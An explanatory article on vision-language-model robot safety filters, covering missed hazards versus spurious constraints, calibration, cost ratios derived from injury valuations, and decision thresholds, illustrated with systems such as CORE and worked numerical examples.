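# Missed hazards and spurious constraints in robot safety: choosing costs, thresholds and a tolerated miss rate

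## How a robot comes to miss a hazard or invent one

Robots that share space with people have to avoid more than collisions. A distance sensor can detect a wall or a table leg, but its readings don't show that a yellow sign means a wet floor, or that a cup of water should stay clear of an open laptop. Several research groups now use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, to identify these hazards. A second component, the safety filter, uses the answer to change or block any planned motion that would break a constraint, such as a rule to keep out of the area around the sign.

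The combination can fail in two ways. A missed hazard is a hazard for which the system imposes no constraint, so somebody may get hurt. A spurious constraint is one the system imposes where there is no hazard, so the robot detours, waits or gives up on a task it could have done safely. Statisticians call a missed hazard a false negative and a spurious constraint a false positive.

### From camera image to altered motion

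*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system of this kind, called CORE. It guards a mobile robot that starts with no map of the building and no list of local rules. Suppose the robot is heading down a hospital corridor and a wet floor sign comes into view.

The camera image goes to a VLM, which in most of the tests is Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. A fixed prompt describes general kinds of danger without mentioning wet floor signs. It also gives the VLM four operators to describe regions: ON a surface, NEAR a solid object, AROUND something whose surroundings are dangerous, and BETWEEN objects that together close off an area, such as a row of cones. The VLM writes a short justification, then a list of safe regions and a list of unsafe ones. If it answers correctly, the safe list contains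 ON(floor) and the unsafe list contains AROUND(wet_floor_sign).

The next step, grounding, gives those words a place in the corridor. A segmentation model, which assigns pixels to named objects, finds the floor and the sign, and the software widens the sign's outline to take in the area around it. It subtracts the unsafe pixels from the safe ones and uses the depth camera to project both kinds onto a floor grid with cells 20 centimetres across. Each cell collects points over time, and the share of safe points serves as the estimated probability that the cell is safe:

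P(safe) = safe points / (safe points + unsafe points)

CORE leaves a cell open if the fraction of safe points in it is at least 0.5. A cell with six safe points and four unsafe ones stays open, though a stricter threshold of 0.8 would close it.

The last step is the filter, which uses a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's position that is positive inside the safe area, zero on its edge and negative outside. In CORE, h is the distance to the edge. The filter changes the planned command as little as it can while keeping h from falling too fast. The permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero at the edge, so a robot that starts inside stays inside. CORE's experiments used the limit dh/dt ≥ −0.25h, which lets the robot approach the edge at up to 25 centimetres per second from a metre away, but only 5 centimetres per second from 20 centimetres away.

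That arithmetic enforces whatever boundary it is given, even a wrong one. If the VLM's lists omit the sign, the grid treats the wet patch as ordinary floor and counts every point on it as safe, and making the cell threshold stricter will not exclude the patch. If the safe list omits the floor, the robot is not allowed to go anywhere, even in an empty corridor.

A robot can also miss a hazard because the VLM is slow. The VLM takes about 4.4 seconds per image, compared with 0.04 seconds for the filter, and at 0.35 metres per second the robot travels about 1.5 metres in that time. CORE also discards measurements closer than 3 metres, because nearby objects obstruct the view, and beyond 7 metres, where depth estimates get worse. A hazard that first appears within 3 metres is therefore not added to the map until the robot sees it from further away.

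### CORE's misses and needless blocks

Ravichandran and colleagues tested the VLM alone on 100 images, then the whole system in simulation and on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, in a laboratory. In the unsafe tasks, the ordinary controller steers the robot towards danger, such as through a line of cones or to within a metre of a working forklift. To succeed, the filter must prevent this, while still letting the robot finish the safe tasks.

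| Test of CORE | Success on unsafe cases | Success on safe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B alone, 100 images | 85% of unsafe regions | 91% of safe regions |
| Simulation, 60 runs | 93.3% (28 of 30) | 96.6% (29 of 30) |
| Spot robot, 30 runs | 86.6% (13 of 15) | 86.6% (13 of 15) |

Three failures occurred in simulation. Two were misses, in which the VLM produced a necessary constraint only from later images, too late to help. In one of these runs, the VLM listed a trash can and a table as obstacles but left out a wet floor sign that was visible in the image. It listed the sign in the other four runs of the same task. In the third failure, noise in the depth measurements put a nonexistent obstacle on the grid, which prevented the robot from completing a safe task.

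Four runs on the real robot failed. In two the robot missed a hazard, and in the other two it was blocked needlessly. One of the needless blocks happened because the VLM produced an overly conservative rule. The other three failures came from grounding, which put constraints in the wrong place or misidentified objects. A misplaced constraint can cause both kinds of failure, since it leaves the hazard open and blocks harmless floor.

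Thirteen successes in 15 runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%, so the drop from simulation to hardware could be partly chance. The image test is larger, but Ravichandran and colleagues use it to estimate the chance of detecting an unsafe region in a single look. To be cautious, they replace the measured 85% with a statistical lower bound of 75%, reduced slightly with distance, so the chance of missing the region is about 25%. They estimate that the robot gets about three looks while it covers 4 metres. If the errors were independent, all three looks would fail about 1.6% of the time (0.25³). Two misses in 30 runs is nearly 7%. That could still be bad luck, but according to the paper, a region that is hard to detect in one image is likely to be hard to detect in the next, so misses should be more common than independence implies.

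Changes to the prompt affected the two errors unequally. When the researchers removed the written justification, success fell from 91% to 61% on safe regions and from 85% to 77% on unsafe regions. Removing the explanation of the safety rules lowered success by five points on unsafe regions and by only one point on safe regions.

### Errors elsewhere in the chain

A robot arm depends on perception in the same way. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a barrier-function filter to an existing control model and raised the share of collision-free episodes from 18.69% to 77.85%. Their proof that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle assumes that the VLM has picked the right object and that the ellipsoid around that object fully encloses it. They attribute most of the remaining collisions to failures of these assumptions: a wrong object, a wrong image region, or an ellipsoid that was too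 small. Other collisions involved parts of the arm that the filter did not model. They also prompt the VLM for exactly one obstacle, so the system will miss a hazard whenever a scene contains two dangerous objects.

A robot can be blocked needlessly even when a person supplies the rule. The system in *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) lets users tell a robot in ordinary language what to avoid. In simulated tests of rules such as keeping off the rugs, an earlier method marked such large areas as off-limits that 45% of its runs timed out. The new system drew tighter outlines, and 5% of its runs timed out. It also obeyed the rule in every run, compared with 70% for the earlier method, so better perception reduced both kinds of error.

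Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2025), similarly reduced both misses and spurious constraints by changing how they prompted a language model. They asked GPT-4o to list the constraints on a robot arm, such as not moving a cup of water over a laptop. A single prompt for the whole list found 78% of the true constraints, but only 29% of the constraints in the answers were correct. Separate prompts for each pair of objects raised those figures to 99% and 60%, so two in five of the listed constraints were still spurious. The researchers adjusted the prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on validation data, so the 99% may overstate how many constraints the method usually finds.

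Some spurious constraints concern objects that do not exist. In *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (2026), GPT-4o found 18 of 19 hazards, missing a cylinder behind another object, and also reported a nonexistent container of flammable liquid. Other spurious constraints concern real objects that cannot harm the particular robot. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (2026) criticises systems that query a VLM at regular intervals for every potential danger, because the resulting catalogue often makes the robot detour around things that only look dangerous.

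Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, traced one such error to its source. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight VLM, had to judge from photographs whether a construction worker was close enough to an excavator to be hit. All 140 photographs showed both a worker and an excavator. The model flagged 65 of the 70 real violations, but also 62 of the 70 compliant scenes.

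Zhou then edited 355 scenes so that the same worker appeared near the excavator, far from it or not at all. Qwen flagged 85% of the near scenes, 76% of the far ones and 11% of those without a worker. A simple classifier could distinguish near scenes from far ones much better from the model's internal activations than from its answers. So the model had encoded the distance, but its answer depended more on whether the worker and excavator were both present.

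### Miss rate, spurious rate and prevalence

Three proportions describe these errors:

- Miss rate = missed hazards / all real hazards
- Spurious rate = harmless cases with a constraint / all harmless cases
- Hazard prevalence = real hazards / all cases

On Zhou's photographs, Qwen's miss rate was 5/70, or 7%, and its spurious rate was 62/70, or 89%. The GPT-4o test with 19 hazards produced four false positives, which *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* reports as 21.1%. That figure divides the false positives by the number of hazards, but a spurious rate would divide them by the number of harmless cases.

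Accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, blends the two error rates in proportions that prevalence sets:

accuracy = 1 − (prevalence × miss rate) − ((1 − prevalence) × spurious rate)

When hazards are rare, the miss rate has little effect on accuracy. At a prevalence of 5%, a robot that never imposes a constraint misses every hazard and is still 95% accurate. In simulation, Ravichandran and colleagues compared CORE with a filter that only avoids physical obstacles. The filter completed every safe task and prevented none of the unsafe ones. Half the tasks were unsafe, so it scored 50%, while CORE scored 95%. If only one task in 20 were unsafe, the same two systems would score 95% and about 96.5%, and the gap between them would shrink from 45 points to 1.5.

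In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) asked three small open-weight VLMs to label 34,912 real camera frames from robots moving among people and furniture as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The best accuracy was 73.37%, compared with 71.6% for answering "safe" every time. Only 4.06% of the frames were truly unsafe, and across all 96 combinations of model and input, the VLMs labelled at most 1.06% of those frames unsafe. They may have labelled some of the rest "potentially unsafe", which a cautious robot would act on, so the miss rate in use could be below 99%. In either case, the accuracy figure does not show how many unsafe frames the VLMs missed.

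### Scores, calibration and thresholds

An engineer can't adjust a yes-or-no answer, but most VLMs can also provide a score. Zhou used the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for HAZARD to its probability for SAFE, so a score above zero corresponds to the answer HAZARD. On the edited scenes, Qwen's score averaged 0.68 with the worker far away and 1.30 with the worker close, both above zero.

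Raising the threshold above zero would clear more of the far scenes but miss more of the near ones. A better score can reduce spurious constraints without adding misses. When Zhou made the decision depend on the distance information inside the model, the spurious rate fell from 64% to 42% at the same miss rate, a reduction that moving the threshold could not match.

To calibrate a threshold, engineers collect labelled examples that were not used in training, called the calibration set, and run the VLM on them. They count the misses and spurious constraints that each possible threshold would have produced, then choose a threshold and fix it before deploying the robot. The threshold in use, together with its miss rate and spurious rate, is the operating point. The counts apply to deployment only if the examples resemble what the robot will encounter. Zhou's distance classifier, for example,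 worked well on edited scenes but did little better than chance on unedited photographs.

The word has a second, related meaning. Farooq and colleagues call a model well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. They sort answers into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. A threshold can work even if confidence and accuracy don't match, as long as hazards tend to score higher than harmless cases. But even a sensible ordering is not certain, since one of the three models, InternVL, tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right if it had only camera images.

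In a hypothetical example of choosing a threshold, a robot makes 1,000 judgments a day, 50 of them on real hazards, so the prevalence is 5%. Its VLM gives each judgment a hazard score, and the scores fall into five bands.

| Score band | Real hazards | Harmless cases | Share that are hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| 2 | 12 | 40 | 23% |
| 3 | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 200 | 1.0% |
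| 5 (lowest) | 1 | 600 | 0.2% |

A threshold separates two bands, and the robot imposes a constraint on everything above it. The threshold can be set in six places, counting the two extremes.

| Robot imposes a constraint on | Missed hazards | Spurious constraints | Miss rate | Spurious rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Band 1 | 20 | 10 | 40% | 1.1% | 97.0% |
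| Bands 1–2 | 8 | 50 | 16% | 5.3% | 94.2% |
| Bands 1–3 | 3 | 150 | 6% | 15.8% | 84.7% |
| Bands 1–4 | 1 | 350 | 2% | 36.8% | 64.9% |
| All bands | 0 | 950 | 0% | 100% | 5.0% |

Accuracy is highest when the robot acts only on band 1, but it then misses 20 hazards a day. Acting on band 2 as well catches 12 of those and adds 40 spurious constraints. Each further band adds more spurious constraints per hazard caught. Band 3 catches five more hazards and adds 100 spurious constraints, band 4 catches two more and adds 200, and band 5 catches the last one and adds 600. How many bands the robot should act on depends on the cost ratio, which is the cost of one missed hazard divided by the cost of one spurious constraint.

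## Pricing a missed hazard and a spurious constraint

Neither error has a single consequence. A robot that misses a wet floor may cross it without trouble, or it may slide into somebody. A robot that stops for an imaginary hazard may lose ten seconds, or it may fail to bring a patient's medicine. To price an error, an engineer lists the outcomes that can follow it, estimates the chance of each, attaches a cost to each, and adds up the results:

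cost of an error = sum of (chance of each outcome × cost of that outcome)

Dividing one total by the other then gives the cost ratio, R. The formula uses the chances that apply once the error has happened, because the miss rate and the spurious rate already measure how often the VLM makes each error.

The result holds only for one task in one place. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended in 99% of them makes 100 mistakes a day. Those mistakes could be expensive in a factory and could kill someone in a hospital.

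### From a miss to an injury

Most misses injure nobody. A robot that fails to recognise a wet floor hurts someone only if it drives onto the wet patch, loses its grip, and slides into a nearby person who doesn't step aside. The cost of the miss is the chance that all of this happens, multiplied by the cost of the injury.

Other safeguards stop some of these chains early. If CORE's VLM leaves a table off its list, a filter that avoids physical obstacles will still keep the robot from driving into it. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for several separate safeguards, including one that screens the robot's plans and another that filters its movements. It notes that a movement filter alone cannot infer that handing someone a knife may be dangerous. The penalty for a miss should therefore be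 higher for the kinds of hazard where the VLM is the only safeguard.

An engineer can multiply the estimated probabilities in a chain of failures only if each estimate assumes that the earlier failures have happened. For example, poor light that hides a spill from the camera may also hide it from passers-by.

### What an injury costs

Governments have to value injuries when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and engineers can borrow their figures. In the United States, the usual starting point is the value of a statistical life, which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission defines in a Federal Register notice (2026) as a person's willingness to pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The US Department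 of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has risen with prices and real incomes.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucks and buses, values injuries as fractions of that amount. The fractions below come from its *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), and the last column multiplies them by $14.2 million.

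| Severity | Fraction of the value of a death | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1,491,000 |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3,777,200 |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8,420,600 |
| Fatal | 1 | $14,200,000 |

These amounts stand for lost quality of life. FMCSA adds medical bills, lost productivity and legal costs separately.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publishes average costs per case that include both kinds of loss. Its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives £2,264,000 for a death at work, £45,600 for an injury that keeps someone off work for at least seven days, and £1,300 for an injury with a shorter absence, all in 2025 prices. At recent exchange rates, the British figure for a death is about a fifth of the American one.

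The price also depends on whose losses the engineer counts. By HSE's estimates, an employer bears £111,200 of the cost of a death and £7,800 of the cost of a longer injury. A warehouse operator that counted only its own losses would get a cost ratio that is too low by a factor of about 20 for deaths and six for longer injuries. HSE advises against using one group's costs alone to judge the benefit to society.

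### Water over a laptop, coffee over a child

Suppose a robot arm carries drinks across a table and spills on one trip in 50. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.) In the first case, the cup holds water and the VLM fails to flag an open laptop beneath the arm's path.

| What follows the miss | Chance | Cost | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spill | 98% | $0 | $0 |
| Spill, no damage | 1.5% | $10 | $0.15 |
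| Spill destroys the laptop | 0.5% | $2,000 | $10.00 |
| Total | 100% | | $10.15 |

The matching spurious constraint makes the arm avoid a picture book that the VLM has mistaken for a laptop. Nine times out of ten, the arm takes a ten-second detour, worth perhaps 5 cents. The tenth time, it finds no way round and a person has to fetch the cup, which takes $1 of their time. The average cost is 14.5 cents, so R is 10.15/0.145, or 70. Avoiding a real laptop has the same average cost, so strictly the engineer should subtract 14.5 cents from the cost of the miss, but that only lowers R from 70 to 69.

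In the second case, the cup holds hot coffee and the VLM fails to flag a small child beneath the arm's path. The arm spills as often as before, and three in four spills don't harm the child. The costs of the harmful spills come from FMCSA's fractions.

| What follows the miss | Chance | Cost | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injury | 99.5% | $0 | $0 |
| Minor scald | 0.35% | $42,600 | $149.10 |
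| Moderate scald | 0.125% | $667,400 | $834.25 |
| Serious scald | 0.025% | $1,491,000 | $372.75 |
| Total | 100% | | $1,356.10 |

If the VLM mistakes a doll for a child, the detour still costs 14.5 cents on average, so R is about 9,350. Moderate scalds are a quarter of the injuries but account for more than 60% of the cost. Only one miss in 800 leads to a moderate scald, so a team would need to observe thousands of misses to measure how often they occur.

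HSE recommends checking how much a conclusion changes when the estimates change. In the five-band example, constraining band 3 adds 20 spurious constraints for each hazard caught, constraining band 4 adds 100, and constraining band 5 adds 600. A band is worth constraining only if R is higher than its figure. If the chances of damage to the laptop were ten times lower, R would be about 7 and the robot should constrain only the top two bands. If they were ten times higher, R would be about 700 and it should constrain all five. The same tenfold changes in the coffee case put R at about 940 or 94,000, and the robot should constrain every band either way. A rough guess is therefore enough for the coffee, but the laptop decision requires better estimates.

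Valuing a child's life more highly than an adult's also makes no difference here. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that set the value for minors, in sensitivity tests, at $26 million, twice the value for adults. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026. The evidence for the higher value came from a few surveys, none about product safety, and the method halved the value of a person's life when they turned 18. Doubling the cost of every scald would raise R to about 18,700, and the robot would still constrain everything.

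### Severity scales for machinery

Machinery engineers usually rank risks instead of pricing them. ISO 12100 is the general standard for assessing the risks of a machine. ISO 13849, which covers the parts of a control system that protect people, includes a decision tree with three questions:

- Severity: is the likely injury slight, or is it serious, meaning normally irreversible or fatal?
- Exposure: are people in danger rarely and briefly, or often or for long periods?
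- Avoidability: can a person get out of the way, or is that scarcely possible?

The eight combinations of answers lead to five "performance levels", from *a*, the least demanding, to *e*, the most. Exposure and avoidability help determine how likely a miss is to injure someone, and severity corresponds to the cost of the injury. If an arm occasionally carries hot coffee over a toddler, the hazard might rate as serious, rare and scarcely avoidable, which gives level *d*. The laptop gets no rating, because the scale covers only injuries. The scale also leaves out the cost of stopping, so it can't supply a cost ratio.

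Each level corresponds to a permitted range of dangerous failures per hour. Prather and Keller (2025) write in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* that the standard for industrial robots typically requires level *d* for the functions that guard against the greatest risks. Level *d* permits less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. By comparison, the robot in the five-band example still misses one hazard a day when it constrains the top four bands, a miss rate of only 2%.

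The two figures measure different things, though. In a report for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller argue that failures per hour suit components that break at random, but work less well for a robot's behaviour, which depends on its surroundings and can be dangerous even when every component works. They were writing about balance and the perception a robot needs for walking, but the point applies equally to a VLM that overlooks a sign.

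### When stopping causes harm

The 14.5-cent figure covers only the time lost to a spurious constraint, so it often leaves out other costs in a hospital. Some nurses at a hospital in Elmhurst, near Chicago, worried at first that Moxi, a delivery robot made by Diligent Robotics, would break down while delivering medication or get stuck in a hallway. They became more optimistic after a successful trial (Medical Xpress, 2022).

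Nurses at a hospital in Washington state had a worse experience with the same kind of robot. In Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse, says Moxi got lost between floors. She and her colleagues would not trust it with blood samples, because a late sample would be unusable and drawing another would delay care for critically ill patients. One nurse said they used Moxi to send sweets to other floors more than for anything else. The hospital dropped the robot in July 2024.

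Neither article reports that a late delivery harmed a patient, and Moxi had trouble with navigation, not with imaginary hazards. But a late blood sample has the same consequences whatever stopped the robot.

A robot can also do harm by stopping in the wrong place. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a road when she found a Starship delivery robot stopped on the curb cut, the ramp she needed to reach the pavement. According to her account on the website of the National Center on Disability and Journalism, she was still in the road when the traffic light turned green, and then managed to squeeze past. The university paused the robot service. The Spoon reported that one of the robots had blocked another wheelchair user earlier that month.

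A nurse told Proof News that Moxi once wedged a colleague into the corner of a lift, and she couldn't get out until the robot reached its floor. None of these accounts mentions an injury or an evacuation. But in a fire, a robot that stopped in a doorway could hold up everyone behind it. An engineer could treat doorways, ramps and exits as places where the robot must not stop, and count stopping there as a hazard in its own right.

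Two-legged robots create a further problem because they need power to stay upright. Cutting the power and locking the joints is a conventional way to make a fixed robot arm safe, but Prather and Keller warn that a humanoid with locked joints may topple. Current models weigh 66 kilograms on average, and a falling one could trap a toddler or an elderly person. Under most safety standards, a stop must not introduce new hazards. A walking robot may have to move to recover its balance before it can stop safely, and those movements can also be hazardous.

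Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes this problem in Digit, the company's two-legged robot. An earlier version relied on a safety controller outside the robot, and the robot fell when communication with the controller failed. Agility then added an onboard safety computer and a controlled stop before the power goes off. It still keeps its deployed robots behind barriers. ISO, the international standards body, is preparing a standard for industrial robots that could become unstable without power. The standard was still a committee draft in June 2026, and it does not cover homes or places open to the public.

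A safety filter normally leaves the power on, so a spurious constraint will make a two-legged robot fall only if the constraint causes another part of the system to cut the power or forces the robot into a movement in which it can't keep its balance. The engineer has to check for both possibilities.

Even a tiny chance of injury can make up most of the cost of a spurious constraint. Suppose the robot arm's tray holds a patient's medicine as well as the coffee, and one spurious constraint in 20,000 delays the medicine long enough to cause a moderate injury. That adds an average of $33.37 to the original 14.5 cents, and R falls from about 9,350 to 40. The robot in the five-band example should then leave the bottom two bands unconstrained. It would miss three more hazards a day and avoid 800 spurious constraints.

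### Whether lost work can outweigh an injury

Some people object to weighing a scalded child against saved minutes at all. They would give safety strict priority, choosing the setting with the fewest missed hazards and considering lost work only to break a tie. Prather and Keller's report includes both sides of this disagreement. Its contributors on the humanoid market write that "a robot should never harm a human", while its contributors on stability conclude that nobody can eliminate the hazards of a robot that has to balance, so engineers can only reduce the risk and evaluate what remains.

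The best argument for strict priority is that one person gains while another is hurt. The operator saves time and the child is burned, and adding the two into a single total treats the operator's gain as if it compensated the child. HSE's figures show how uneven the split can be, since an employer bears only about 5% of the cost of a death at work.

The calculation is also open to error and manipulation. Kim and colleagues note that real-world datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures, so engineers know least about the most serious outcomes. The Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its doubled value for children partly because it could appear to inflate the benefits of regulation. A rule that doesn't use prices is less open to such doubts.

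The US Congress has sometimes waived cost-benefit analysis for product safety rules, as it did in Reese's Law, which covers button batteries. But even then Congress did not give safety unlimited weight, since shops can still sell button batteries and some children will still swallow them.

The best argument for a single scale is that any robot that does useful work takes some risk, so every threshold implies how bad a miss is relative to a spurious constraint. An operator who constrains bands 1 to 3 and leaves band 4 open is treating a miss as being as bad as between 20 and 100 spurious constraints, even if nobody has written that down. Writing it down lets other people challenge it. The official values for a life are less callous than they may sound, because they are based on what people would pay to reduce small risks to themselves, not on a price at which anyone would sell their life.

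Strict priority amounts to an infinite cost ratio. In the five-band example, any ratio above 600 already makes the robot impose a constraint whatever the VLM's score, so the VLM serves no purpose and raising the ratio further prevents no more misses. Finer bands would not help, because a VLM can almost never rule out a hazard completely.

Assigning injuries an infinite cost also leaves the cost ratio R undefined when both a missed hazard and a spurious constraint can injure someone, as with coffee and medicine on the same tray. A defender of strict priority could respond by counting injuries from both errors and ignoring only the lost work. That barely changes R in this example, because the lost work was worth 14.5 cents. But it requires measuring a scald and a delayed dose on the same scale, and R is still infinite for any robot whose stops never hurt anyone.

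Machinery standards fall between the two. The performance level doesn't depend on how much production a stop would cost, but every level permits some dangerous failures. An operator could treat a VLM the same way by first fixing a tolerated miss rate (α), the highest the system may have, and then using prices to choose among the settings that meet it. Saved time could then never justify a miss rate above α. But somebody still has to choose α, and any value above zero again implies a finite price for a miss.

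## Turning costs into a loss function and a threshold

Suppose a VLM estimates a probability p that a laptop lies beneath the robot arm's path. The arm can go ahead, or the safety filter can constrain its motion. Going ahead leads to a miss with probability p, and constraining leads to a spurious constraint with probability 1 − p. If one spurious constraint counts as one unit of cost, a miss costs R units, and the expected costs are:

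- going ahead: p × R
- constraining: 1 − p

Constraining is cheaper when 1 − p is less than p × R, which rearranges to:

constrain if p > 1 / (1 + R)

For water over a laptop, where R was about 70, the threshold is 1.4%, so the arm should take the detour even when the object is almost certainly not a laptop. The rule covers only two actions, so a robot that can also ask a person needs another threshold.

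Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general version that also prices the two correct decisions. Let S be the cost of a spurious constraint, M the cost of a miss, G the cost of going ahead when there is no hazard, and C the cost of constraining when the hazard is real:

threshold = (S − G) / ((S − G) + (M − C))

For the laptop, S and C are both 14.5 cents, G is zero and M is $10.15, so the threshold is exactly 1/70. Doubling all four costs or converting them to pounds does not change the threshold. If C exceeds M, so that avoiding the hazard costs more than hitting it, the robot should never constrain.

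C is easy to get wrong. Elkan gives the example of a public dataset of German loan applicants. Its cost table charges the bank for turning down a good customer but not for turning down a bad one, although the bank lends nothing in either case and the two entries should be equal. An engineer would make the same mistake by charging 14.5 cents for a detour around a picture book and nothing for a detour around a laptop, on the grounds that the second detour was correct. At R = 70 the mistake barely changes the threshold, but if a miss cost only 20 cents, the faulty table would give a threshold of 42% instead of 72.5%.

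### The threshold in the five-band example

A loss function assigns a cost to every outcome. Here a miss costs R, a spurious constraint costs 1 and a correct decision costs nothing, so the average loss is:

average loss = (R × prevalence × miss rate) + ((1 − prevalence) × spurious rate)

When R = 1, this is the share of judgments that are wrong, so an engineer who maximises accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad.

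In the five-band example, the share of real hazards in each band can serve as p. At R = 50 the threshold is 2.0%. Band 3 is above it at 4.8%, and band 4 is below it at 1.0%. The robot therefore constrains bands 1 to 3. This leads to three misses and 150 spurious constraints a day, so the daily loss is 50 × 3 + 150 = 300. Dropping band 3 would raise the loss to 450, and adding band 4 would raise it to 400.

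| Cost ratio R | Threshold | Robot constrains | Missed hazards | Spurious constraints | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | Bands 1–2 | 8 | 50 | 130 |
| 50 | 2.0% | Bands 1–3 | 3 | 150 | 300 |
| 200 | 0.5% | Bands 1–4 | 1 | 350 | 550 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | All bands | 0 | 950 | 950 |

One robot can use several thresholds, because the engineer can change the ratio R for each kind of hazard without changing the VLM. The ratio of 9,350 for hot coffee over a child gives a threshold of about 0.01%, and the ratio of 40 for the tray that also holds medicine gives 2.4%. Elkan makes the same point about credit cards, where a bank can reasonably refuse a large transaction that is probably legitimate because the loss from fraud grows with the amount.

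### Why the probabilities have to be accurate

The rule compares p with a number that is often very small, so an error in p can reverse the decision. Suppose the VLM is overconfident and reports a 0.1% chance of a hazard for every case in band 4, where the true chance is 1.0%. At R = 200 the robot would leave the band open and miss three hazards a day instead of one.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, call this dependence on calibration a main weakness of cost-based thresholds. The scores Zhou measured in Qwen show how far off a VLM can be. When the worker is far from the excavator, the average score corresponds to a 66% probability of a hazard. Any R above 1 puts the threshold below 50%, so a robot that treated such scores as true probabilities would stop for most distant workers.

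According to Elkan, naive Bayes classifiers, an older type of statistical model, usually rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The remedy is to find the threshold by experiment. For a robot, an engineer would try each threshold on the calibration set, compute R × misses + spurious constraints, and keep the one with the lowest total.

That takes a lot of data when R is high. Band 5 contains one hazard in 601 cases. If an engineer collects another 601 cases from the same band, there is a 37% chance that none of them is a hazard, in which case the band will look perfectly safe.

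Prevalence causes a separate problem. Test sets often contain as many hazards as harmless cases, as Zhou's photographs did, while a working robot may meet one hazard in 20 cases. Elkan gives a formula for the correction, which is simplest in terms of odds, p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (odds of a hazard in deployment / odds of a hazard in the calibration set)

A case that scores 50% on a balanced set has odds of 1. At a prevalence of 5%, its odds are 5/95, so its probability is 5%. A cut-off of 50% chosen on the balanced set therefore acts like a cut-off of 5% in deployment, which corresponds to R = 19. The correction assumes that hazards look the same in the calibration set as in deployment, and that harmless cases do too. It can't make up for a calibration set that contains the wrong kinds of hazard.

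### The cost ratio implied by an existing threshold

Many systems have a threshold that nobody derived from costs. Solving the rule for R gives the ratio that would justify a threshold t:

R = (1 − t) / t

A cut-off of 10% implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a spurious constraint, and a cut-off of 1% implies 99 times. A cut-off of 50%, the default in much classification software, implies that the two errors are equally bad.

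CORE used a setting of 0.5 for its floor grid. If its share of safe points were a calibrated probability, this setting would treat entering a dangerous cell as no worse than avoiding a harmless one. The stricter setting of 0.8 closes a cell when the chance of danger exceeds 20%, which implies R = 4. A ratio of 70 would require a setting of about 0.986, and one unsafe point among 50 would then close the cell. Noise in the depth camera would close many harmless cells, so CORE would need better grounding to use such a ratio.

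If the scores are not calibrated, an engineer can instead count outcomes in the bands on either side of the threshold. This method gave the ratio of between 20 and 100 implied by constraining bands 1 to 3. Using the totals would be misleading, because that robot makes 150 spurious constraints and catches 47 hazards, which would suggest a ratio of only about three.

In *Conformal Tradeoffs*, Zwart (2026) calls a similar exercise with calibrated classifiers "inverse pricing" and recommends it for planning, not for certifying a system. A ratio can be implied without anyone having chosen it.

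### Weighting the training examples

An engineer can account for the costs by setting the threshold, giving hazards more weight when training the model, or building severity into a calibration method that comes with a statistical guarantee.

Training usually minimises a total penalty over all the examples. If every hazard counts R times, the model learns to report a higher probability:

reported probability = Rp / (Rp + 1 − p)

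When p is 1 / (1 + R), the reported probability is 0.5. A model that could fit the data perfectly would therefore make the same decisions with weighted training and a cut-off of 0.5 as with ordinary training and a cut-off of 1 / (1 + R). Removing harmless examples has the same effect as weighting hazards, and at R = 50 an engineer would keep one harmless example in 50.

Using both methods counts the costs twice. If an engineer trains with weights of 50 and then also lowers the cut-off to 1/51, the effective ratio is 50 × 50, or 2,500, and the robot in the five-band example constrains everything.

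Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, because rebalancing had little effect on the Bayesian and decision-tree methods of the time. With a large VLM, this also lets a hospital change the threshold without retraining the model. Weighting can still help a model that is too simple to fit all the data, by making it fit the high-cost cases better, though it then fits the low-cost cases less well.

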